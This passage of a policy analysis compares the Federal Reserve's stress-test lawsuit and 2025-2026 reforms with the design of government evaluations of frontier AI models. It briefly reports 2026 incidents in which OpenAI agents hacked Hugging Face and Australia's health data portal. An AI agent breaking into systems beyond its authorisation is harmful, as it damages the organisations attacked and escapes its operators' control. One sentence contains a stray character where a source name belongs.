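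The groups turned these objections into legal claims, mainly under the Administrative Procedure Act. This law requires a federal agency to publish a proposed rule, take comments and answer the significant ones before the rule can have the force of law. The Fed had done this in 2020 for the stress capital buffer, but the buffer formula only subtracts one capital ratio from another and adds dividends. The scenario and the models determine the ratio subtracted, so the groups argued that the models and scenarios were also rules that needed notice and comment.

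They also called the unpublished models "secret law". The Act requires agencies to publish their rules, and the Constitution requires the government to give fair notice before it restricts what people can do with their property. The groups said secrecy made appeals nearly useless, because a bank did not know the standards it had to meet.

The plaintiffs' last claim was that the Fed had given inadequate reasons for keeping the models secret. In 2017 the Fed had acknowledged that more disclosure would have significant public benefits but decided against full publication, partly because banks might game the test.

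The groups wanted the Fed to take comments before the 2026 stress test. They did not ask the court to abolish the test or the buffer. To show that comments could help, they pointed to separate capital rules that the Fed and other regulators had proposed in 2023. Small businesses, civil-rights advocates and academics criticized that proposal, and the Fed's leaders promised to change it substantially. This is good evidence that comments can change a rule, but not that they make it more accurate.

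### One rule or many decisions

In March 2025 the groups asked the court to rule without a trial. They wanted the court to bar the Fed from using its existing framework after that year's test unless the framework complied with the law, according to ABA Banking Journal's *ABA, co-plaintiffs file joint motion with Federal Reserve to stay proceedings* (2025). The Fed replied on April 29 that it did not have to publish its models or take comments on them. It cited laws from 1933 and 1983 that, in its view, let it set capital requirements for individual firms as part of supervision.

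The dispute depended on the distinction between a rule, which applies to a whole group, and an adjudication, in which an agency decides one party's case. In American Banker's *Fed defends stress test authority even as it explores changes*, the law professor David Zaring explained that the stress test has features of both. The Fed gives all the banks the same test but sets a separate buffer for each.

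The Fed's policy of using the same models for every bank makes the models less accurate for unusual banks, and it also helped the banks argue that they were rules. The Bank Policy Institute pointed out that the Fed had long described its test as consistent, comparable and uniform, which is how a general rule works. If the Fed had adjusted its models for each bank, the buffers would have looked more like individual decisions.

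The banks could have hurt themselves by winning the case. Zaring thought the worst outcome for them would be if the Fed made the test part of ordinary supervision, where it could be less uniform and transparent. Graham Steele, a former Treasury official, thought the Fed's legal argument was sound but that recent court decisions made its chances less certain. The Fed might protect its wider powers from a hostile judge by conceding on the stress test.

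On May 23, 2025, both sides asked the court to pause the case. In the Bank Policy Institute's *Joint Motion To Stay Proceedings* (2025), the Fed said it expected to publish its models in full by September 30 and to propose taking comments on scenarios and material model changes in future years. The court granted the pause and later extended it, and on October 1 the parties asked for another extension, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Plaintiffs, Fed seek extension of court stay in stress test lawsuit* (2025). The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's web page on the case, *Bank Policy Institute v. Federal Reserve* (2024), still listed it as pending in August 2026 and showed no ruling on the claims.

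The banks therefore got most of what they wanted without setting a legal precedent. The Fed's duty to take comments comes from its own regulation, which a later Board could try to repeal. Another agency that ran a secret test, whether of AI or something else, could still argue that the law did not require it to take comments.

### The proposals of 2025

The Fed made its first proposal on April 17, 2025, while it was still fighting the lawsuit. Under the proposal, the Fed would average each bank's results over two years to reduce swings in the buffer, and new buffers would take effect three months later than before.

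The Fed made the larger proposal on October 24, when it released its models and the draft 2026 scenario together. Bowman said the Board had committed to more transparency "in an effort to avoid litigation" (Federal Reserve announcement, 2025). ABA Banking Journal (2025) reported that she was disappointed it had taken a lawsuit to make the Board act.

The Fed's staff explained the plan in a memo to the Board, *Proposals to enhance the transparency and public accountability* (Aiken, Williams and colleagues, 2025). The Fed would publish each model's equations, variables and coefficients, along with its known limitations and the alternatives staff had considered. A bank could then calculate how a new line of business would affect its buffer, and an academic could challenge the choice of equation.

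The Fed would take comments on a model change only if it was material. Under the proposed definition, a change was material if, on the previous year's scenario and data, it could have either of these effects:

- move any bank's projected CET1 ratio by at least 0.2 percentage points
- move the banks' ratios by at least 0.1 points on average, ignoring the direction of each change

Suppose a new model raises the ratio by 0.15 percentage points at half the banks and lowers it by 0.15 points at the other half. The changes cancel out, but their average size is 0.15 points, so the Fed would have to take comments. If the new model changed one bank's ratio by 0.15 points and no other bank's, the Fed could adopt it without taking comments. For a bank with $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, a change of 0.15 points equals $750 million of capital.

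The definition covered only new models and conceptual changes to existing ones. The Fed could apparently still update an equation with another year of data without asking for public comment, even if this changed the results. Such updates would help keep the models current but leave banks with some surprises.

The Fed also needed time to take comments on the scenario, so it proposed a new calendar.

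| Step | Old calendar | Proposed calendar |
|---|---|---|
| Date of the balance sheets used in the test | December 31 | September 30 |
| Draft scenario | Not open to comment | Around October 15, with at least 30 days for comments |
| Final scenario | By February 15 | By February 15 |
| New buffer takes effect | October 1 | January 1 |

Under the proposed dates, the balance sheet behind a new buffer would be 15 months old when the buffer took effect, compared with nine months under the old calendar. It would be 27 months old by the time the next buffer replaced it.

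Aiken and colleagues acknowledged that the process could delay model changes while risks built up in areas the test treated mildly. They expected public scrutiny to improve the models and increase confidence in their fairness. Barr objected that the Fed should have asked, before publishing the models, whether disclosure was a good idea. He also doubted that the staff had the resources to publish the models and scenarios, answer the comments and run the test every year.

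### Buffers frozen until 2027

The new process soon delayed the capital requirements. The public had until January 22, 2026, to comment on the models, but the Fed extended the deadline to February 21, according to RegAlert's *Extension of Comment Period for Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability* (2025). The Fed had to settle the 2026 scenario by mid-February, before it had received all the comments.

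The Board decided to run the 2026 test but keep banks' existing buffers until 2027. Six governors voted for this on February 2 and only Barr voted against it (Federal Reserve, 2026). Governor Lisa Cook called the freeze necessary to preserve the program's credibility, according to FindKnowDo's *FRB Finalizes 2026 Bank Stress Tests*.

Barr (2026) replied in *Statements on Stress Test Capital Buffer Extension* that the freeze was an example of the stagnation he had predicted. He wanted the Fed to follow its usual practice and set buffers from the latest test. He also dissented from the 2026 scenario decision because the Fed had adopted several model changes that made the test milder but not others that would have kept it realistic.

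Both sides had a reasonable argument. Setting requirements with models that the public was still reviewing would have been awkward, especially while a lawsuit over that practice was on hold. But for banks that took the 2025 test, the buffers in force at the start of 2027 will depend on balance sheets from the end of 2024. Banks that have become riskier since then have not had to hold more capital for it, and those that have become safer have had to wait for lower requirements.

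### What the Fed adopted

The Board approved the final rules 6 to 1, and the Fed announced them on September 30, 2026. Chairman Kevin Warsh and his predecessor, Jerome Powell, who was still a governor, voted in favor. Barr again cast the only vote against.

The first rule requires the Fed to seek public comments every year on its scenarios and on material model changes. It also changes the test calendar and the framework for designing scenarios, and settles the models for the 2027 test, according to Anadolu Ajansı's *Fed, bankaların stres testine yönelik değişiklikleri tamamladı*. The second rule averages results over two years, starting in 2028 so that the average includes only results from models the public could comment on. 鲍 reports that both rules largely follow the 2025 proposals.

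The Fed expects the changes to reduce the year-to-year volatility of capital requirements by about 50% without materially changing their overall level. Averaging applies only to banks that took the test in both years, so a smaller bank that takes it only in even-numbered years would apparently still have a buffer based on one result.

### Steadier buffers that respond more slowly

Suppose that a bank's results would give it a buffer of 3.0% one year and 5.0% the next. With averaging, its buffer in the second year is 4.0%:

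(3.0% + 5.0%) ÷ 2 = 4.0%

Whether this is an improvement depends on why the result rose. The table, which holds dividends constant, compares a bank whose results go up and down with one that has become permanently riskier.

| Year | Fluctuating result, % | Averaged buffer, % | Lasting increase, % | Averaged buffer, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0 | – | 3.0 | – |
| 2 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 4.0 |
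| 4 | 5.0 | 4.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The first bank no longer has to raise capital one year and release it the next. In the third year, the second bank's buffer is one percentage point lower than it would be based on its latest result alone. If the bank has $500 billion of risk-weighted assets, that is $5 billion less capital, just after its risk has increased. When a bank becomes safer, the same delay keeps its buffer too high.

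A little algebra shows where a 50% reduction could come from. If *X* is the result for one year and *B* is the averaged buffer, the change in the buffer is

*Bₜ* − *Bₜ₋₁* = (*Xₜ* − *Xₜ₋₂*) ÷ 2

With two-year averaging, the buffer's annual change is half the difference between results two years apart. If results vary randomly around a stable level, that difference is typically no larger than the difference between consecutive years, so averaging halves the typical change in the buffer. If each year's change is permanent and independent of the last, averaging reduces the typical change by only about 29%. The Fed's estimate also covers its other reforms, but averaging alone would reduce the typical change by about half if most changes in the results were temporary.

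Averaging can also make a buffer more accurate, but only by reducing errors that differ from year to year. Suppose the model's estimate for a bank is typically half a point too high or too low. If the errors in two years are independent, averaging the two results reduces the typical error to about 0.35 points. But if the model overstates the bank's losses by half a point every year because it leaves out something about the bank's business, the average will be off by half a point too. Averaging therefore doesn't help with the main problem of using one model for unlike banks.

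Juan Matias De Lucchi's *Smoothing the Stress Test* (Levy Economics Institute, 2026) points out that averaging currently makes capital requirements slightly stricter. Banks' combined fall in capital shrank from 2.8 percentage points in the 2024 test to 1.6 points in 2026, so an average that included an earlier year would be higher than the latest result. De Lucchi thinks the smaller fall is misleading, because the test counts the extra income that banks earn from high interest rates but not the full losses on their bonds. If the Fed corrected this, projected losses would rise and averaging would delay the increase in requirements.

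### How banks and critics responded

The Bank Policy Institute and the American Bankers Association welcomed the final rules. In a joint statement, they said transparency and public participation had produced a better framework, which would make the test more accurate and help banks plan their capital. Barr said the changes would significantly weaken the test and, with it, the banks' ability to withstand a crisis.

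Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at Better Markets, which campaigns for stricter financial regulation, went further. He thought the test was becoming too hollow to set capital requirements at all, and that the Fed should instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses, challenge banks' assumptions and make them correct problems. His proposal is close to Barr's alternative, which Sarah Flowers of the Bank Policy Institute had called inconsistent with the law and with the Fed's commitments to the court, according to Banking Dive.

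Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to the aim of making buffers more predictable. "Certainty is the opposite of what a stress test is designed to provide," she said in July 2025. Her argument is stronger for keeping the scenario unpredictable than for keeping the buffer unpredictable. A bank should have to prepare for recessions it does not expect, but changes in its buffer that are unrelated to its risk do not protect it.

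Large banks reportedly paid out a record amount to shareholders after the 2026 test. This is weak evidence that the reform has already reduced capital, because the 2026 results did not change any bank's buffer. The reform's effect on capital will be easier to judge once banks have new requirements.

### Three reasons to accept a result

A bank or a member of the public could accept a test as legitimate because the regulator has legal authority to impose it, because people can see and challenge the regulator's reasoning, or because the test has proved accurate. The reform affects each of these three grounds differently.

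The plaintiffs challenged whether the Fed could turn stress test results into requirements without notice and comment. They never disputed its authority to run the tests, which Congress had given it. The new process addresses much of their objection, although no court has ruled that the old process was unlawful or that the new one is sufficient.

The reform's main effect is to open the Fed's reasoning to challenge. Previously, a bank could contest its own result after the test, with limited knowledge of the models. Now banks, academics and consumer groups can object to a material change before the Fed uses it, and the Fed must answer significant objections.

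The reform does least to show that the models are accurate. Outsiders can check whether an equation makes sense, but they lack the confidential loan records needed to repeat much of the Fed's work. Comments may improve the models, but commenters may also miss errors. The old stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had legal authority and a published model, yet it badly underestimated their losses.

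Accuracy and open procedure can also conflict. The Fed can correct a weak model sooner if it does not have to take public comment first, but banks then have to trust that the correction is an improvement. In 2009 supervisors designed and completed a test within months, without a comment period. That was easier to accept in an emergency than it would be for an annual requirement.

The American hacking benchmark is weak on all three grounds if the government uses it to block models. The executive order doesn't authorize the NSA to reject a model, the reasons are secret, and outsiders can't check the accuracy. The banks' legal argument would not apply easily to a truly voluntary test, because such a test imposes no duty. The argument would apply much more easily if Congress required every frontier developer to take the same test and imposed extra safeguards on any that crossed a threshold.

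### A year of comments on a test that lasts months

The Fed took a little over 11 months from publishing its models to adopting the final rule. That is slow for banking but manageable, because new mortgages change little from one year to the next. By contrast, Anthropic announced four versions of its Mythos model between April and November 2026. An AI evaluator that followed the Fed's timetable could finish answering comments about a test after several generations of models had taken it. The test might also have become too easy by then, as the FrontierMath Tier 4 problems did within 14 months.

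Developers could take advantage of the delay. Suppose new tools raise a model's score from 45% to 65%, and the threshold for extra safeguards is 50%. If the evaluator cannot use the tools until it has answered every significant comment, the developer has a reason to send long objections. Even a weak objection could be worthwhile if answering it took two months and the developer planned to replace the model in three.

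Congress could reduce this problem by requiring public comment on the parts of the test that change slowly and letting the evaluator update the rest. The Fed does something similar with its scenarios, letting the public comment on both the general framework and each year's figures.

| Part of the AI evaluation | Possible procedure |
|---|---|
| Dangers covered, rule for setting thresholds, right to appeal | Full notice and comment every two or three years |
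| Number of attempts, computing budget, effort spent on tailoring tools | Comments every year, with urgent changes allowed in between |
| Individual tasks and tools | Changes at any time under the published method, with independent review |

For an urgent change, the evaluator could publish its reasons at once, take comments for 30 days and decide within 90 days whether to keep the change. If it decided the change was a mistake, it could rerun the affected tests. The law would need to allow this explicitly, because American courts usually read exceptions to notice and comment narrowly.

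The evaluator would also need to define a material change differently from the Fed, which proposed to measure a change using the previous year's scenario and bank data. A new set of AI tools might not raise the scores of last year's models, which could not use them well, but might raise the scores of this year's models by 20 points. The evaluator should therefore measure a change's effect on the newest models it can get.

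Averaging scores over two years would be a poor choice for AI. If a developer's best model scored 30% on a hacking test last year and its successor scores 80% now, the average is 55%. If extra safeguards were required at 60%, the successor would be exempt because of the earlier model's low score. An evaluator that wants steadier scores can average several runs of the same model, which reduces the effect of chance without hiding a real increase in ability.

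## What bank stress tests rest on that AI evaluations lack

Banks and the Fed often disagree about how much a bank would lose in a recession, but both measure the loss in dollars and can look back at earlier recessions. The law requires the test, and a bank that does badly usually only has to hold somewhat more capital. AI evaluators have little of this. Some of the gaps come from the technology, while Congress could close others by passing a law.

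### A loss in dollars

The Fed can add a $203 billion loss on credit cards to a $23 billion loss on home mortgages, because a dollar lost on either costs a bank the same. Evaluation scores can't be added this way. Suppose a new model scores 60% on hacking tasks, up from 50%, and 25% on biology tasks, down from 30%. The unweighted average rises, so the new model looks more dangerous. If biology counts three times as much as hacking, the average falls. Someone has to choose the weights on grounds other than the scores.

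*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* proposes a way to convert scores into a common unit. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies three numbers:

Expected harm = failure rate on the benchmark × prevalence × severity

Prevalence is how often the situation arises in real use, and severity is the damage each time harm occurs. Suppose a model gets 100,000 requests a year from criminals to write fraudulent emails, helps with 10% of them, and each time it helps, a victim loses $200. The expected harm is $2 million a year. Suppose the model also gets 100 requests a year to sabotage a factory, helps with 1% of them, and each time it helps, the factory suffers $5 million of damage. The expected harm from sabotage is $5 million a year, which is larger than the harm from fraud even though the failure rate is lower.

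The second and third numbers are hard to estimate. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, built models of nine kinds of cyberattack. Each model multiplies together the number of attackers, the number of attacks each one attempts in a year, the chance of success and the damage per attack. They first estimated these factors for attackers who made little or no use of AI, then asked how the factors would change if attackers had an AI model that could solve benchmark tasks of a given difficulty.

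Nine security experts made these estimates for ransomware attacks on small and medium-sized companies. The researchers also had an AI model play five kinds of expert. Its probability estimates were close to the humans', but its estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. The resulting increases in total risk could differ more than tenfold.

Errors grow quickly when an estimate multiplies several factors. If four factors are each 80% too high, their product is about ten times the true value (1.8⁴ ≈ 10.5). Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers yet. An estimate this uncertain could help a regulator decide which dangers to study first, but it could not support a requirement as precise as the stress capital buffer, where a 15% error in projected loan losses can matter.

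*A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), a companion paper, describes the goal as enabling a regulator to say, for example, that a score above a certain level implies, with 90% confidence, more than $1 billion of expected damage a year. According to *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025), a researcher named Righetti has made a similar conversion for bioterrorism. Developers may be far from this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave one company 14% for risk modeling. The company rated the likelihood and severity of harms, but the reviewers could not tell how it reached its ratings.

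### A record of past losses

The Fed fits its models to real defaults. Severe recessions are rare, so the Fed still has to extrapolate, but it knows how many loans defaulted and how many did not.

The list of AI incidents is short. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* describes two from 2026, in which OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and got into Australia's health data portal. To turn such a list into a rate, a regulator would need to know how many agents ran without incident and how many incidents nobody noticed. The same number of break-ins would suggest a much higher risk in 1,000 runs than in a billion.

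Reporting laws could build a better record, but they need clear definitions. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the EU's reporting duty depends on what counts as a "serious incident". The Act defines this term only for AI systems (models set up for particular uses), not for the models themselves. Two developers could therefore report different events and both believe they had complied.

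Even a complete record would age faster than the Fed's, because a new frontier model may have abilities that no earlier model had.

Hacking is the most promising case, because criminals already cause measurable damage. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* suggests that researchers review a risk model if it predicts ten times as much damage and actual damage does not rise. This check would be useless for a rare catastrophe, because the evaluation is meant to prevent the event that would supply the data.

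### A remedy that comes in degrees

The Fed can raise a bank's capital requirement by a tenth of a percentage point without closing the bank. Capital also absorbs losses that nobody predicted. A bank that raised equity to survive a recession can use it to cover losses from fraud, but a filter that blocks hacking requests does not block requests for help with a biological virus.

The remedies for a dangerous model have been much blunter. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026, defenders lost access along with attackers. Kelley (2026) reports in *Industry and academia call on administration to free Anthropic's AI model* that more than 30 people from industry and academia signed a letter asking the administration to free the model, partly because network weaknesses needed patching.

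A limited release is one intermediate step. On June 26, at the government's request, OpenAI first offered GPT-5.6 to only a small group of trusted partners. The administration approved a broad launch by July 8, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

A regulator could make the delay increase gradually with the score. Suppose a score of 50% or more brings a 30-day delay, and a small error moves a model from 49% to 51%. The error adds 30 days. If each point above 40% brought one day of delay instead, the same error would add only two days. This could work for a hosted model, but less well for a downloadable one, which the developer cannot recall if the delay turns out to be too short.

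Microsoft's *Learning from other domains to advance AI evaluation and testing* groups bank stress testing with fields where tests may produce useful information about risk rather than mainly trigger enforcement. This description fits the Fed's exploratory scenarios, but since 2020 the Fed has also used the results of its main test to set capital requirements by formula. An AI regulator with only blunt remedies has a better reason than the Fed to use some of its tests only to gather information.

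### The money behind the 2009 test

Microsoft also published a case study of stress testing by Kathryn Judge, a law professor at Columbia University, in *Learning from other Domains to Advance AI Evaluation and Testing*. Judge argues that the 2009 test could be rigorous because Congress had already given the Treasury $700 billion, which it could use to recapitalize any bank that could not raise enough from investors. Judge writes that regulators without such means hesitate to run a public test that might reveal a problem and make it worse.

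Economic theory supports this. *Runs versus Lemons* (Faria-e-Castro, Martinez and Philippon, 2017) models a government deciding how much to reveal about its banks. If it reveals little, investors cannot tell good banks from bad ones and may refuse to fund either, but if it reveals a lot, they may run from the weak banks. Public money reduces the danger of a run, so the government can reveal more. A government with more money to offer may even end up spending less than one with less.

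The events of 2009 partly fit the theory. Nine of the ten banks that needed capital raised it privately within six months, according to Barr, who was then at the Treasury. But the government had already put just under $190 billion into 18 of the 19 tested firms and was also guaranteeing bank funding, so it is hard to say how much the promise of further money contributed.

Judge argued in *Stress Testing During a Pandemic* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2020) that a stress test in a crisis has to be robust, relevant and disclosed. She found meaningful weaknesses in the Fed's 2020 test by that standard.

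Money alone would do less to fix the problems that an AI evaluation finds. A weak bank lacks capital, so the Treasury's offer of capital solved the problem the stress test revealed. If a test shows that a model can break into hospital computers, paying the developer doesn't remove that ability. The government needs a way to limit the harm and a way to keep an honest result from ruining the developer.

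For hacking, early access for defenders comes closest to the first. A government that could organize software repairs quickly during that period would have less reason to fear a bad result. No similar repair exists against biological weapons made with a model's help, though stockpiled vaccines and protective equipment might reduce the damage.

Protection from lawsuits could help with the second. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify developers that volunteer. Certification would protect these developers from liability when customers misuse their models. This would give companies a reason to join, but it could leave victims with the losses, and it would not help anyone contain a dangerous model.

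The government could also compensate developers for delays. If a two-month delay costs a company $300 million, the company has a strong incentive not to look for dangerous abilities. A $200 million contract to use the model for defense during those months would remove most of that incentive. The contract would also reward the company for building a dangerous model, so the payment should stay below the cost of the delay.

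### The law and the independence of the tester

Congress requires the Fed to test banks every year, and the Fed has detailed data and examiners who know the firms. The American review of AI models rests on an executive order that disclaims any power to license them. The Center for American Progress concludes that the administration has nevertheless created a licensing system without explicit authority from Congress. *What Should Be Done* (2026), by a writer at the Foundation for American Innovation, reached much the same conclusion in June.

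The secrecy creates practical problems too. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that it was still unclear in October which models the framework covers and whether developers in it may share models with foreign governments. If they may not, Britain's institute could lose access to American models. Congress could settle such questions by statute, as the EU largely has for its own evaluators.

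A paper by Mingyan (Iris) Liu, published by the Federation of American Scientists on October 9, 2026, criticizes the American review because the director of the NSA helps set the classified threshold and then decides which models meet it. Nobody outside the process can catch a mistake, so a harmless model could be delayed needlessly or a dangerous one could escape review. Developers also cannot check whether the government treats their competitors the same way, which gives them less reason to volunteer.

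Liu proposes that federally funded research centers, such as MITRE and MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, run the tests. These nonprofit centers already do classified work, and their contracts restrict outside business, so they don't depend on AI developers for money. The process would have five steps:

1. The agencies named in the order write the classified benchmarks.
2. A developer volunteers a model, and the Defense Department assigns it to a center.
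3. The center tests the model in isolation and keeps full logs.
4. The center reports that the model exceeds the threshold, does not exceed it, or remains undetermined.
5. The NSA director makes the final decision with the report in hand.

The federation estimates this would cost $30 million to $75 million in the first year and $20 million to $50 million a year afterward, for roughly 15 to 30 evaluations. That is about $0.7 million to $5 million per evaluation. Liu prefers the research centers to the Commerce Department's testing center, which may have too few staff to finish within 30 days.

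The proposal would make the testing more independent of developers than of the government. The Defense Department funds the centers and also oversees the NSA, whose director could still overrule the centers. The threshold would remain secret. But a director who overruled the centers would be contradicting a written record, and a developer could use the same logs in an appeal if the government let it see them.

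Banking does not fully separate these roles either. The Fed writes and runs its own test, but a separate group validates the models and the Fed's governors vote in public on the rules. The AI review has fewer of these checks, so it needs outside assessors more.

### A handful of developers

Between 18 and 33 firms have taken the Fed's stress test each year since 2013. The Center for American Progress names three American companies with a clear lead in AI and five others in the United States and China that are developing frontier models.

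Statistical shortcuts are unreliable when there are few firms. When a bank doesn't file details of a small portfolio, the Fed can use the median loss rate of other banks. With three developers, the median is one company's figure. An evaluator estimating the usual gain in score from better tools would have the same difficulty. If developers' true gains have a standard deviation of 10 points, the average has a standard error of about 1.8 points with 32 firms and 3.5 points with eight.

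A regulator can, however, study eight companies closely. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) argues that the law should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. That approach is closer to bank supervision, where examiners look at the whole firm. It would also let a regulator examine internal use and security, which no test of a finished model can measure.

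### Whether other countries would follow

A national test would miss models released in countries that don't require one. Nathan Barnard, in a study of what stress testing can teach AI regulators, finds some reason for optimism. Stress tests spread around the world after 2008, including to China, without explicit coordination between central banks. Countries might have attracted business by sparing their banks the tests, but Barnard finds no race to the bottom, partly because the American test of 2009 looked successful and other central banks wanted to copy it.

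The spread was more coordinated than this suggests. Central banks already met in the Basel Committee, and by Barnard's own account the Basel II standard included stress testing before the crisis. The number of countries that test banks is also a poor measure of how strict the tests are. In 2018, for example, the United States kept its test but exempted many banks.

Governments also have a stronger incentive to test banks than to test AI developers. When a bank fails, depositors and taxpayers in its own country usually suffer first. The harm from an AI model can fall mostly on people abroad, so the developer's government may have less reason to act. The Fed can test the American subsidiary of a German bank, but a government can do little about model weights that its citizens download from another country.

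AI testing bodies have spread partly through international agreement. According to LawAI, Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an AI Security Institute, fulfilling a commitment it made under the Seoul Declaration in 2024. This is evidence that governments want to understand frontier models, but weaker evidence that they will impose costly tests on their own developers. The British institute, for example, still relies on companies' consent.

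### Three designs compared

A regulator could borrow from banking in three ways.

| Design | What it keeps from banking | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| One test for all | Equal treatment and a tester independent of the firms | Attention to unusual developers |
| A common core with a supplement for each developer | A shared test, plus examiners' knowledge of each firm | Full comparability |
| Common reporting standards with separate tests | Data in the same form from every firm | A supervisory model |

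Giving every developer the same test would give outsiders the clearest comparison and developers the least room to argue for exceptions. The best objection is that nobody could tell whether the test was good. The choice of tasks would largely determine which developer looked most dangerous. A recession would eventually expose a bad bank model, but AI evaluations have no common unit of measurement or record of losses, so a bad choice of tasks could go unnoticed for years.

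With a common core and a supplement, every developer would take the same core tests, such as a hacking test, and examiners would then study whatever made each company unusual. For Moonshot, this might be how easily users can retrain its published weights, and for Anthropic, how it vets Mythos customers. Barr similarly suggested letting the Fed set an individual capital requirement for a bank in exceptional cases, based partly on supervisors' judgment, much as Britain does. The Systemic Risk Centre (2026) also recommends that supervisors and banks each build their own models and run their tests at the same time.

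The strongest objection to the supplement is that officials could use it to favor or punish a company. The risk is greater when the field has only a few developers and the government is also a customer or an opponent in court. The Center for American Progress raises this concern about the administration's dispute with Anthropic. A regulator could reduce the risk by publishing its reasons for each supplement and letting developers appeal, but it would have to keep some discretion for the supplement to be useful.

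Common reporting standards would be the easiest to introduce. Each developer would keep its own tests but use the same form to report the model version, tools, incidents, and numbers of attempts and runs. Regulators in different countries could use the same form without agreeing on a threshold. The best objection is that a standard form would not make a developer search hard for a dangerous ability. The German banks underestimated default rates when low estimates let them hold less capital.

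Suppose the threshold for extra safeguards is 50%, and a model completes 45% of the hacking tasks with standard tools and 60% with tools built for it. The single test scores the model below the threshold. The supplement scores it above the threshold if the examiners build or obtain the better tools. Under the reporting standards, the result depends on whether the developer tried those tools, but the report would at least show if it had not.

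For hacking, the core with a supplement is the best of the three, because evaluators already have tasks they can run on every model. For biological risks and models' own behavior, where measurement is weaker, common reporting is a more realistic start. Experts in Microsoft's project warned that early design choices are hard to undo, which is another reason not to settle on a single test too soon. Bank supervisors did something similar in 2009, when they started from the banks' own estimates.
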